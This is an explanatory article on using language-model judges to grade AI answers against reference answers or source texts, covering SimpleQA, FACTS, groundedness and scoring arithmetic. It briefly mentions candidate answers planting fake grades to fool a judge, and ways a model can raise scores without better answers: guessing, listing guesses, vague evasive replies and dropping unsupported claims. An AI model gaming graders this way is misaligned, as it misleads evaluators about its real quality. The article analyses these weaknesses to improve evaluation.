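# Checking AI answers against a reference answer or a source text with a language-model judge: what the check can and cannot verify

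## What it means to check an answer against a text

A language-model judge is a language model that reads an answer, usually one that another model wrote, and returns a verdict on it. Researchers began using judges because human grading is slow and expensive and because older automatic methods often mark good answers wrong. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) reviewed 3,334 conference papers on text generation. They found judges in under 1% of the papers from before 2023 and in 46% of those from 2025, when judges were slightly more common than human evaluation.

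Some judges get only a question and an answer and have to rely on their training, which is called reference-free judging. Others also get a second text to compare the answer with, usually a reference answer or a source. A reference answer is a stored answer that the makers of a test treat as correct. The judge checks whether the answer being evaluated (the candidate answer) means the same as the reference answer on the points the question asks about. A source, also called the grounding context, is a document or a few retrieved passages that the candidate answer should be based on. The judge checks whether the source supports every claim in the answer.

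Both checks compare one text with another. Readers of the results generally want to know whether the answer is true. To infer from a pass that it is, they must also assume that the reference answer or the source is right.

### Where people use the two checks

Comparison with a reference answer is the standard way to score question-answering benchmarks. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a well-known example, OpenAI's SimpleQA, which has 4,326 short questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (reference answer: Michio Sugeno). Each question must have a single, indisputable answer, which keeps the comparison easy. A ChatGPT model compares the candidate answer with the reference answer and grades it as correct, incorrect or not attempted. One person wrote each question and its reference answer,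 with a link to a supporting web page, and a second person answered the question independently. The question was kept only if the two answers agreed.

The same comparison can supply the reward during training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several responses to a problem, a checker compares each one with an answer key, and training makes the rewarded responses more likely. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, write the reward as $r = V(x, y, y^*)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $y^*$ the reference, and $r$ is 1 or 0. The checker $V$ is often an ordinary program with rules for comparing numbers and formulas, but it can also be a language model. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes a recipe that uses a language model for both the training reward and the final evaluation. A wrong verdict does more harm in training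 than on a benchmark, because the model learns from it.

Checking an answer against a source text suits tasks in which the model is given a document to work from. Summarisation is the oldest of these. Vectara, a company that builds retrieval systems, runs a public leaderboard for which models summarise short articles using only the article. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes how an automatic checker estimates the share of each model's summaries that contain hallucinations, meaning material that the article contradicts or does not support. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a collection of documents, puts the passages it finds into the model's prompt and has the model answer from them. *RAG System for Supporting Japanese Litigation Procedures* (2025) discusses a system of this kind for legal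 work and a score for it, which is the share of claims in the response that the retrieved passages support.

Google's FACTS Leaderboard uses both checks. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, distinguish factuality with respect to a given context from factuality with respect to general world knowledge. Two of the leaderboard's four parts grade answers to short factual questions against reference answers, and a third checks whether the model's response stays within a document it was given. The headline score is the average of all four. Cheng and colleagues sensibly advise reading the parts separately, because a single "factuality" score invites readers to treat different properties as one, even though a model can do well on one and poorly on another.

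### Three properties that can come apart

Reference match means that a candidate answer has the same meaning as the reference answer, as far as the question asks. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the candidate "secondary school" and the reference "secondary school teachers". These mean different things out of context, but they are equivalent as answers to the question of what types of teachers are retiring the most. The paper also treats the relation as asymmetric, since a candidate can add relevant information to the reference and still pass, but fails if it leaves relevant information out.

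Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, write the judge's verdict as

$$v_i = \mathrm{LLM}(q_i, r_i, c_i),$$

with $q_i$ the question, $r_i$ the reference answer and $c_i$ the candidate answer. There is no term for the world in this expression. If $r_i$ is wrong, the verdict that the protocol calls for is still the one that agrees with $r_i$.

An answer is grounded if the source supports every claim in it. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) test a claim $s$ by asking whether an ordinary reader of the source $P$ would agree to the sentence "According to $P$, $s$". In their example, the source gives George Harrison's date of birth (25 February 1943) and the release date of his first solo album (November 1968), and the claim is that he was 25 when the album came out. The source doesn't state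 his age, but a reader can work it out from the two dates, so the claim passes.

Checking an answer against a text means checking whether the text entails the answer, that is, whether the answer must be true if the text is true. A false text can entail a false answer, so an answer can pass this check and still be wrong. Rashkin and colleagues state that their test does not judge whether a statement is factual, and that anyone who wants to judge that must also assess the quality of the source.

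Factual correctness is the property that an answer is true in the world and answers the question.

An invented example shows how these differ. A museum opened in 1996, but its leaflet mistakenly gives the date as 1998. A visitor-information system uses the leaflet as its source, and a benchmark includes the question "In what year did the museum open?" with the reference answer "1998". The table gives three possible answers.

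| Candidate answer | Reference match | Groundedness in the leaflet | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1998" | yes | yes | no |
| "1996" | no | no | yes |
| "1998, in a building by the architect Ilse Marwick" | yes | no | no |

The first answer passes both checks although it is false, and the second fails both although it is true. The third answer matches the reference, because the question asks only for a year and the architect's name contradicts nothing in the reference answer, though a strict grader might object to the extra detail. But the answer is not grounded, because the leaflet doesn't mention an architect. Naming Marwick adds an unsupported claim, meaning one that the source neither states nor implies, and the claim would be unsupported even if Marwick had designed the building.

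If the leaflet and the reference answer both had the right year, "1996" would have all three properties. That is presumably the usual case, which explains why people so easily confuse the properties. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) notes that a response can be correct but ungrounded, or grounded but incorrect because the source is wrong.

In some settings, users want a check to penalise a statement that is missing from the source text, even if it is true. *Towards Clinical Encounter Summarization* (2021), which covers summarising a hospital stay from earlier notes, argues that faithfulness to the notes is far more important than factuality in the wider sense, because new information without support in the notes makes the summary less transparent, whether or not it is accurate. A doctor who cannot find where a statement came from has no good way to check it.

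### Outside knowledge

The source check is stricter when the reader may use less outside knowledge. One judge prompt, in *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026), tells the judge to fail a statement that adds any detail missing from the document, "even a plausible one". That rule would decide the architect example. But almost all reading draws on some background knowledge. Rashkin and colleagues describe a source that gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a claim that the whole *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader also has to know that those three films make up the trilogy.

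In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) propose a formal definition of when a document supports a sentence in its summary. Let $D$ be the document, $E$ external knowledge about the world, and $s$ the sentence. The document supports the sentence if $D \models s$ ($D$ entails $s$) and contradicts it if $D \models \neg s$. If it does neither, the sentence is "out-dependent" when it follows from $D$ and $E$ together, and "fabricated" when it does not. In their example of an out-dependent sentence, a news story mentions the green jackets that the golfer Jack Nicklaus had earned, and the summary says he won the Masters Tournament. Readers who know that Masters winners receive a green jacket would see a paraphrase, while others would see an added fact. On average, about 9% of the model-written sentences they examined were out-dependent, enough to change a model's score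 noticeably depending on whether annotators count such sentences as supported.

These definitions assume that $D$ and $E$ do not contradict each other, but in the museum example they do. Once the premises include both "opened in 1996" and "opened in 1998", every sentence follows from them in classical logic, so the out-dependent label no longer distinguishes between sentences. The scheme therefore covers documents that leave out a fact, but not documents that get one wrong.

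Other definitions are much looser. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used DeepEval, a tool that scores faithfulness as the absence of claims that contradict the source. Answers produced without a source scored 0.978 out of 1 because there was nothing for them to contradict. The answer with the architect's name would pass under this definition. Two "faithfulness" scores can therefore measure different things, so it helps to know which definition each is based on.

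Parametric knowledge is what a model has stored from training, as opposed to what its prompt tells it. Some benchmarks test this knowledge, such as *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a cleaned-up set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions for models that answer without search or other tools. The judge has parametric knowledge too, which complicates both checks. A judge that learned the museum's real opening date in training may pass "1996", even though that answer should fail the comparison the judge has to make. Lee and colleagues hold that when agreement with the supplied reference answer is the only standard, an ideal judge goes by the reference answer.

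### Counting a judge's mistakes

A false acceptance is a pass for an answer that should have failed, and a false rejection is a fail for an answer that should have passed. Gupta and Joshi call these false positives and false negatives, with the rates

$$\rho^+ = P(\text{pass} \mid \text{should fail}), \qquad \rho^- = P(\text{fail} \mid \text{should pass}).$$

The words "positive" and "negative" are confusing in this field because their meanings can swap. A tool that detects hallucinations may count a sentence it flags as the "positive".

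Whether a judge should accept an answer depends on the standard. Passing "1998" for the museum is correct if the standard is the reference answer, but a false acceptance if the standard is the truth. Gupta and Joshi define errors relative to the reward that the designer intends, which leaves the choice of standard open. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, compare judges with human labels and count correct answers marked wrong and wrong answers marked correct. But their human annotators marked each answer against a set of reference answers. The resulting error rate therefore measures how well the judge makes that comparison, and a mistake in a reference answer could mislead both the annotator and the judge without adding to it.

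Plain accuracy is a poor summary when most answers are good. If 90 out of 100 answers are good and a judge passes all 100, it is right 90% of the time but catches none of the 10 bad ones. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of bad answers flagged and the share of good answers passed. For this judge, those shares are 0 and 1, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as guessing. In Gupta and Joshi's symbols, balanced accuracy is $1 - (\rho^+ + \rho^-)/2$.

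Cohen's kappa, $\kappa = (p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, measures how far the agreement between two raters, $p_o$, exceeds the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, given how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement. The judge that passes everything gets a kappa of 0. The correction for chance can be large. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) report in *Reliability without Validity* that 85% raw agreement with human preferences on MT-Bench, a benchmark of paired chatbot answers, corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, replaced kappa with the closely related Scott's pi after learning of theoretical problems with kappa.

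### From string matching to judges

Automatic grading began with exact match, which passes an answer only if it is identical to a reference answer. It therefore fails "Napoleon" when the reference is "Napoleon's", an example from Bulian and colleagues. Word-overlap measures are less strict. Token F1 gives partial credit for the words that two short answers share, and BLEU and ROUGE do something similar for longer texts. But "P is not equal to NP" earns an F1 of 0.84 against "NP is not equal to co-NP", though it is the wrong answer. In 2020, as *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (2026) recounts, Maynez and colleagues found hallucinated content in over 30% of machine-written summaries and showed that ROUGE scores did not track it. Researchers then trained models to compare meaning. To check answers against references, Bulian and colleagues trained a classifier called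 BEM on human ratings of whether one answer could replace another, given the question. To check summaries against sources, systems such as FactCC used models of natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text entails another, to compare each summary sentence with the document. But labelled examples for training such detectors were scarce, and chat models had begun to write long, conversational answers that string matching handled badly. For example, the "contains" method passes any response that includes the reference answer, even "not 1998 but 1996". A language-model judge needs only an instruction, and *Revisiting NLI* (2025) reports that such judges capture meaning better and agree more closely with human ratings, but require much more computation. Partly for that reason, the older methods are still used. Of 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation that Ilia and Aziz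 surveyed, 26 used a language-model judge, 19 used word overlap and 14 used exact or fuzzy matching. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) returns to a small trained classifier to compare answers with references using less computation.

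## How a judge grades an answer against a reference answer

To grade an answer, a program fills a template with the question, the reference answer and the candidate answer, adds written rules and usually a few worked examples, and sends the result to the judge. The judge replies with a label. *Model Grading*, the manual for the grading functions in an evaluation tool from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a typical default. The judge reasons in writing and finishes with "C" for correct or "I" for incorrect. The program reads only the last grade in the reply, because the judge might have copied an earlier "C" from a fake grade in the candidate answer.

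The judge normally can't look anything up, and many prompts also forbid it from using outside knowledge. The prompts in *BERT-as-a-Judge* and in *KVFocus* (2026), a paper on making RAG systems faster, restrict the judge to the question, the reference and the candidate answer.

### The rules of the SimpleQA grader

Google's SimpleQA Verified and FACTS Parametric both reuse the SimpleQA grading prompt with changes. In the original prompt, Wei and colleagues define an answer as correct if it fully contains the reference answer and contradicts no part of it. An answer is incorrect if it contradicts the reference in any way, even tentatively. It counts as not attempted if it neither gives the full reference answer nor contradicts it.

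One example asks which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The reference answer is Wout Weghorst. An answer that names him and adds the minutes of his goals is graded correct. "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" is graded incorrect, although it contains the reference answer, because the question has only one answer and this response adds a second name. An answer that names Weghorst and adds that van Dijk may have scored too is also graded incorrect.

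Expressing doubt does not by itself make an answer incorrect. The prompt also uses a question about the names of Barack Obama's children, and it lists as correct a response saying that most people would answer Malia and Sasha but that the speaker would have to double-check. A response that gives a wrong name is still incorrect, even if it is hedged.

The line between "incorrect" and "not attempted" is harder to draw. A bare "Malia" appears among the incorrect examples, while "Malia" with an admission of not knowing the other daughter appears under "not attempted". Neither openly contradicts the reference. Presumably the bare name fails because it reads as a complete list, but this isn't in the written rules, so the judge has to infer it from the examples.

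The rules allow an answer to leave out details in the reference that the question didn't ask for. If the reference is "Season 7, Episode 20: White Wedding" and the question asks in which episode two characters married, either the number or the title is enough. If the question asks for a city and the reference is "San Francisco, California", "San Francisco" passes. A misspelled name passes if it is clearly the same name.

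Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers and disagreed with the grader on two. They estimate that roughly 3% of the questions are faulty, and the grader applies its rules to whatever reference answer it receives, including the ones for those questions.

### Why equivalence depends on the question

Under the one-way relation of Bulian and colleagues, an answer may add relevant information to the reference but may not omit any. The relation also rules out misleading additions and excessive padding. It is a better test than whether the two answers are "semantically equivalent", the wording judge prompts often use, if that wording is taken literally. What counts as relevant depends on the question. In the earlier museum example, the question asks for the opening year and the reference is "1998". "May 1998" passes because it includes the year, while "the late 1990s" fails because it doesn't.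 If the question had asked for the decade, "the 1990s" would have matched the reference "1998".

In human ratings collected by Bulian and colleagues, "rain" failed against the reference "infrequent rain" for a question about the typical weather of Southern California, because it left out "infrequent". For a question about acquired conditions that cause immunodeficiency, raters accepted "HIV/AIDS, or the use of immunosuppressive medication" although the reference gave only HIV/AIDS. Units can differ too. A sea-level rise of 0.5–1.4 m is the same answer as 50–140 cm if the question names no unit. Occasionally a judge needs the source passage as well as the question. For a question about who Tesla thought would run the world, "Queen Bees" matches "women", but only a reader of the passage in which he used the metaphor can tell. Bulian and colleagues gave their raters that passage, but a SimpleQA-style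 judge doesn't get one.

Whether a judge can tell if an answer matches the reference therefore depends largely on how the question is written. The SimpleQA question writers could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would be right. They had to ask for the city or the company. Once the question specifies the level of detail, an answer that gives less is incomplete, such as one that gives only the year when the question asks for the month and year.

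Other graders try to give vaguer answers partial credit. The judge in *KVFocus* uses a five-level scale and lowers the score of answers that are too vague. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026) replaces the single reference with a hierarchy of accepted answers, and a separate judge decides which of two answers is more fine-grained. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) have the judge label each answer as equivalent to the reference, more specific, coarser, partial or different. The first two count as a full match. When they ran earlier graders twice on the same answers, verdicts such as "coarser" and "partial" were among the least repeatable, while plain decisions between correct and incorrect were far more stable. A finer scale therefore records real differences between answers, but it depends on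 verdicts that judges make less reliably.

### Answers that made the grader waver

*SimpleQA Verified* describes a search for answers that the original SimpleQA grading prompt handled badly. The researchers collected responses from several models and had the judge grade each one ten times at a temperature of 2.0, a setting that makes word choice highly random. They then read the responses whose grades varied most. This method can find unstable grades, but not a mistake that the judge makes all ten times.

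One unstable case asked how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify per hour by 1913. The reference was 200, and the candidate answer was three stars a minute, or 180 an hour. The original prompt required a number to be right to the last significant figure of the reference. Its example accepted both 115k and 124k for a reference of 120k, so the final zero there was a placeholder. If the zeros in 200 are placeholders too, 180 passes, because anything from 150 to just under 250 rounds to 200, but if they are exact, it fails. The judge had no way to determine which reading was right, which is probably why its grades split. Elsewhere, the prompt contradicted its own rule by accepting a height of 1.75 m for a reference of 1.73 m.

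The new version drops the rounding rule and includes an acceptable range in the reference answer. Counts up to 50 and inherently exact quantities need an exact match. Answers for other quantities can be off by about 1% either way up to 10,000, and by about 5% above that. For example, the reference for the number of UN Volunteers serving in 2019 was 8,282, and it now includes a range of 8,199 to 8,365. An answer of 8,333, which the old grader had failed, now passes. A reference of 200 would normally get a range of about 198 to 202, so an answer of 180 would fail every time.

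This makes the grades consistent, but the width of the range is still a convention. One question asks for the "exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, and the reference answer is 2,111,578. The old grader failed an answer that was off by 46. The new range runs from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157, so an answer can now be off by 100,000 and pass. On the same 1,073 questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score (explained below) rose from 56.5% to 58.4% when the researchers added the ranges.

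In another case, the question asked who was governor of Assam from 16 February 1949 to 27 May 1949, and the reference answer was Sri Prakasa. The candidate answer named him but added that he served until 27 May 1950 and that the period in the question fell within his tenure. The added date conflicts with what the question implies, but not with the reference. Under the revised prompt, the judge grades only the direct answer and ignores additional information, including corrections to the question, unless it contradicts the reference, so this answer passes.

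The researchers also found disagreement over responses that avoid the question. One model wrote that it could find no Colombian footballer called Juan Guzmán, and another wrote at length that the series *Severance* never gives the number of years a character worked in his department. The revised prompt has more examples of such responses, all graded as not attempted.

The revised prompt also changed how the judge grades multiple guesses. Under the original prompt, the judge graded a response as incorrect if it offered "Malia and Sasha" along with two wrong pairs of names. Under the revised prompt, the judge grades such a response as not attempted, unless it eventually commits to one guess, in which case the judge grades that guess. This was meant to keep a model from gaining anything by listing possibilities until one is right. All the changes together lengthened the prompt from 963 words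 to 1,124.

### Extra labels, repeated grades and panels

FACTS Parametric, the part of Google's leaderboard that tests what models know without a search tool, adapts its grading prompt from SimpleQA's. Cheng and colleagues added a fourth label, "unknown", for when the judge can't tell whether the response and the reference agree. They report that the label made an already accurate grader more accurate.

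An "unknown" counts against a model's overall accuracy as much as an error does, because that measure is the share of responses graded correct. Feng and colleagues found that 79–89% of the answers their earlier graders marked with a similar "cannot judge" verdict were correct. If the same holds for FACTS Parametric, the label lowers scores slightly.

Cheng and colleagues have the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, grade every response three times and average the grades. This reduces the effect of randomness in the judge's output. According to UK AISI's manual, grades for borderline answers can change from run to run under the usual settings, and setting the temperature to zero reduces this variation but doesn't always eliminate it. Averaging doesn't correct errors that the judge makes every time.

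Judges from different companies might not share such errors. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), a test of what models know about teaching children to read, takes the majority verdict of three judges, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Cheng and colleagues also tried a mixed panel, with one grade each from Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4. The panel ranked the models in the same order as Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, so they kept the single judge for simplicity. This is decent evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on the choice of judge, which matters because Gemini 2.5 Pro is itself on the leaderboard. It is weaker evidence that individual grades are correct, since a ranking can stay the same despite many wrong grades if they are spread evenly across models.

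### From grades to a score

OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) states the goal as answering as many questions as possible while keeping wrong answers to a minimum. These pull in different directions for a model that is unsure, so the benchmark combines two percentages. Let $c$, $i$ and $n$ be the numbers of correct, incorrect and unattempted answers. Overall accuracy is $A = c/(c+i+n)$, and accuracy on attempted questions is $P = c/(c+i)$. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

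$$F_1 = \frac{2AP}{A+P} = \frac{2c}{2c+2i+n}.$$

In the second form, a wrong answer adds two to the denominator and a non-answer adds one, so declining to answer counts half as much against F1 as an error does. The revised SimpleQA prompt therefore reduced the penalty for listing guesses by moving such responses from "incorrect" to "not attempted".

FACTS Parametric reports the same measures. For GPT-5 and o3 the calculation is

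$$\frac{2 \times 55.7 \times 64.3}{55.7 + 64.3} = 59.7, \qquad \frac{2 \times 57.0 \times 58.2}{57.0 + 58.2} = 57.6.$$

| Model | Overall accuracy (%) | Not attempted (%) | Accuracy on attempted (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 57.0 | 1.9 | 58.2 | 57.6 |
| GPT-5 | 55.7 | 13.3 | 64.3 | 59.7 |

These scores are from 2025 and are included only to illustrate the arithmetic. All three measures use the same grades, but o3 is ahead on overall accuracy, while GPT-5 is ahead on the other two because it declined to answer far more often. GPT-5 mini, a more extreme example, declined about two thirds of the questions and got only 16.0% of all questions right, yet its accuracy on attempted questions (49.6%) was higher than that of GPT-5.1 (48.7%), which got 43.2% of all questions right.

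Which model did better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Wei and colleagues suggest an alternative score that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a non-answer and $-p$ for a wrong one, where $p$ reflects that harm. With $p = 0$, the score is overall accuracy, and o3 scores higher. If every response that is neither correct nor a non-answer counts as wrong, GPT-5 was wrong on about 31% of questions and o3 on about 41%, so GPT-5 scores higher once $p$ exceeds about 1/8.

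F1 also rewards guessing. Wei and colleagues point out that a guess with better than even odds always raises the expected score. A less likely guess also raises it if its chance of being right exceeds half the current F1. GPT-5 had an F1 of 59.7, so its threshold was about 30%. If it had guessed on every question it declined and got 30% of those guesses right, its F1 would have stayed the same, and a higher share would have raised it.

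Epoch AI, a research group that runs the SimpleQA Verified questions itself, reports plain accuracy because it is easier to interpret. According to its page on *SimpleQA Verified*, since August 2026 it has also told models that wrong answers carry no penalty and that they should always give their best guess. Before the change, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. Across the models Epoch AI retested, the average share of questions declined fell from 15% to under 1%. When hardly any model declines, the three measures nearly coincide, but the test no longer measures whether a model can tell when it doesn't know.

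### What happens to the rest of a long answer

A SimpleQA reference is typically a name, a date or a number, while a model's answer can run to several sentences. The judge looks for the reference in the answer and for statements that contradict it. A reference as short as "Sri Prakasa" leaves very little to contradict, so the judge can pass the Assam answer even if no one has checked whether he served until May 1950.

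Many graders deliberately check only the final answer. The prompt in *BERT-as-a-Judge* instructs the judge to ignore any reasoning or explanation around it. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), an answer passes if its conclusion matches any of the reference answers, even if it is longer and includes extra explanation. This is reasonable for a benchmark that tests whether a model knows one particular fact, but it becomes a problem when someone takes a pass to mean that the whole response is correct.

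For *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) built a set of answers with a known number of errors. One of the questions is from whom the United States won its independence. The original answer is a paragraph about Independence Day, and four altered versions contain more and more false details. The first moves the adoption of the Declaration from 4 July to 5 August 1776, and the third also has the wrong year and calls the holiday an unofficial event. The first three versions still say that the colonies left British rule, so a judge that followed the SimpleQA rules would have to pass them against a short reference such as "Great Britain". It would fail only the fourth, which says that the colonies left Spanish rule. Gharsallah and colleagues instead compare the versions with a full-length reference answer, which the false dates contradict.

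With a longer reference, the result depends on whether the judge splits the reference into claims and looks for each one in the candidate answer, or splits the candidate answer and looks for each claim in the reference. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) compares the two methods. Splitting the reference finds omissions but leaves anything the candidate adds unchecked, while splitting the candidate finds additions but easily misses omissions. On one dataset, half of the candidate answers left out half of the reference's content. GPT-4.1 recognised 87% of these as incomplete when it split the reference, 16% when it split the candidate, and 61% when told to do both in one prompt. The incomplete answers were made by mechanically cutting reference answers in half, which suits the first method very well, so the gap might be smaller for answers that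 models write themselves.

Another part of the FACTS Leaderboard, which asks questions about images, judges omissions and contradictions separately. Human annotators write a list of facts for each question and mark some as essential. The judge gives one verdict on whether the response covers the essential facts and another on whether it contradicts anything on the list, common knowledge or the image. A response has to pass both. In one example, a model's description of a mural covers all four essential facts but places the artist's signature inside the mural in white letters. The list includes a non-essential fact that the signature is below the mural in black, and the judge cites that entry in failing the response. A judge given only the four essential facts would have had no text about the signature to compare with the response.

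## How a judge checks an answer against a source document

A source usually contains far more text than a reference answer, so a judge can compare every statement in a long response with it. The usual method has four steps. A language model splits the answer into short claims. The system finds the passage of the source that bears on each claim, and the judge decides whether that passage supports it. A rule then combines the verdicts, most often into a fraction:

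$$\text{support score} = \frac{\text{claims that the source supports}}{\text{all claims in the answer}}.$$

The judge sees only what the earlier steps pass on to it, so a careful reader can still return a wrong verdict.

### Splitting the answer into claims

Suppose a museum leaflet offers residents free entry on the first Sunday of the month, and an answer repeats this correctly. A model that splits this sentence into separate claims may produce "Residents get in free" and "Entry is free on the first Sunday of the month". Each claim leaves out one of the leaflet's conditions, so a strict judge fails both, even though the leaflet supports the original sentence.

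Splitting can also hide an error. "The museum closed in 2003 because of a flood" may become one claim about a closure and another about a flood. If the source mentions both events without connecting them, both claims pass, and the judge never checks whether the flood caused the closure.

Other pieces, such as "It reopened two years later", don't make sense on their own. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) describes the usual remedy, decontextualisation, in which a model rewrites each claim so that a reader can understand it without the rest of the document. This puts back some of the information that splitting removed, which conflicts with the aim of keeping claims short. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) credits Wanner and colleagues with avoiding this conflict by keeping the claims short but using their context when checking them. The paper's own method searches for passages on the who, what, when,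 where, why and how of a claim, then scores those passages against the full claim.

Rewriting also carries a risk, because if the model replaces "it" with the wrong subject, the judge will check a claim that isn't in the answer. The splitting prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) lets the model reply "Cannot be decontextualized" instead of guessing. This is safer, but it leaves a statement in the answer without a verdict. The prompt also requires the model to identify the relationships in a sentence before splitting it, which should help with cases like the flood.

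Some text, such as examples and hypothetical cases, makes no checkable claim. A splitter that treats everything as a claim will extract this text too, and *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that this can penalise an answer unfairly. Filtering it out takes judgement. "The museum has the finest Roman glass in the region" could be read as an opinion or a factual claim, and only a factual claim needs support.

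### Finding the passage and reaching a verdict

If the source is short, the judge can read all of it and look for the relevant passage itself. RAG systems retrieve many passages, and a common shortcut is to compare a claim with each passage separately. Carmel, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *SIGIR 2025*, report on a competition, the LiveRAG Challenge, that scored answers in this way. Teams built RAG systems on a shared collection of 15 million web documents, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet extracted the claims $C_a$ from each answer $a$ and compared them with the retrieved passages $R$:

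$$F(a,R) = \frac{1}{|C_a|}\sum_{c \in C_a} \max_{r \in R} \mathrm{NLI}(c,r).$$

The NLI (natural language inference) term is 1 if the passage $r$ entails the claim $c$, $-1$ if it contradicts the claim, and 0 otherwise. The score ranges from $-1$ to 1, so a contradicted claim cancels out a supported one.

Because the formula takes the maximum, one supporting passage is enough even if another passage contradicts the claim, but that one passage has to contain all the support. In the earlier example, George Harrison's age follows from two dates. If those dates are in different passages, neither passage entails his age, and the claim scores 0. Some of the competition's questions, including some comparison questions, needed at least two documents, so some teams may have lost points they deserved under this rule.

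Length limits have a similar effect. Carmel and colleagues evaluated only the first 300 words of each answer and the first ten passages, so a claim supported only by the eleventh passage counted as unsupported. They also report that one team badly hurt its score by cutting its passages short. This was probably BagBag, which shortened its passages aggressively and scored $-0.91$. That score is hard to reconcile with the formula, which gives $-1$ only if every passage contradicts the claim. Shortening a passage would more often remove support than create a contradiction, so the scoring program may have penalized missing support more harshly than the formula does.

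Some prompts let the judge give a more detailed verdict than yes or no. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a prompt that tells the judge to give each sentence one of four labels. In the prompt's example, the source states only that apples are red fruits and bananas are yellow fruits. "Apples are red" is supported, "Bananas are green" is contradictory and "Bananas are cheaper than apples" is unsupported. "Enjoy your fruit!" gets the fourth label, which is for sentences that need no support.

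For each sentence it marks as supported, the judge must quote an excerpt that fully entails it, which gives a human reader something to check. The judge may join several excerpts if the support is in more than one place. It may use world knowledge only if it is "truly trivial", and the prompt leaves the judge to decide what qualifies.

### Combining the verdicts

Under an all-or-nothing rule, an answer passes only if the judge passes every claim. Let $f$ be the chance that the judge wrongly fails a supported claim, and let $n$ be the number of claims. If the mistakes are independent, a fully supported answer fails with probability

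$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

A judge with a 5% false alarm rate per claim fails $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$ of fully supported answers that contain 20 claims. It fails 23% of those with five claims and 92% of those with 50. To fail only 5% of fully supported answers with 20 claims, the judge would need a false alarm rate of about 0.26% per claim.

A judge's mistakes tend to cluster. A judge that misreads a table in the source may fail every claim based on that table, so the same number of false alarms falls on fewer answers. If the false alarms always came together, only 5% of answers would fail. Most judges' mistakes are presumably somewhere between independent and fully clustered.

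The rule catches most bad answers, but some of them fail only because the judge wrongly rejects a supported claim. Suppose the same judge misses a fifth of unsupported claims, and an answer contains one unsupported claim and 19 supported ones. The answer passes only if the judge misses the unsupported claim and accepts all the others, which has a probability of $0.2 \times 0.95^{19} \approx 0.075$. So about 92% of such answers fail, although the judge detects the unsupported claim in only 80% of them. Since only 36% of fully supported answers pass, the balanced accuracy is about 0.64.

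Scoring an answer by the fraction of its claims that the judge marks as supported is more lenient. A judge that wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims would give a fully supported answer 0.95 on average. But a flawless judge would also give 0.95 to an answer with 19 supported claims and an invented drug dose, because every claim has the same weight. The score alone therefore can't show whether the answer contains a dangerous error or the judge rejected a supported claim.

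Leaving out hard claims also raises the fraction. If the source supports 16 of an answer's 20 claims, the score is 0.80, and deleting the other four raises it to 1. That may improve the answer or remove the part the user needed. In *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Huang (2026) reviews a method that deliberately does something similar by scoring the claims in a draft and making the draft less specific. Huang notes that the method's guarantee doesn't ensure an informative answer. The score also depends on how the splitter divides the answer into claims. If it turns a supported sentence into six claims and an unsupported one into a single claim, the answer gets 6/7 instead of 1/2.

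### FACTS Grounding and evasive answers

The document-based part of Google's FACTS Leaderboard began as a separate benchmark, FACTS Grounding. It has 1,719 examples, about half of them public. Each consists of a document of up to 32,000 tokens (word pieces), a request that calls for a long response, and an instruction to use only the document. People wrote the requests, which include question-answering, summarizing and rewriting tasks.

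The judges decide whether each response answers the request and whether the document or the request supports all of it. One unsupported informative claim is enough to fail a response. A model's score is the share of responses that pass both tests, averaged over the judges.

If the judge didn't test whether a response answers the request, a model could score well by saying very little. In an example from Jacovi and colleagues, a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the model responds that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue". The financial report fully supports that sentence, but the response gives no reasons.

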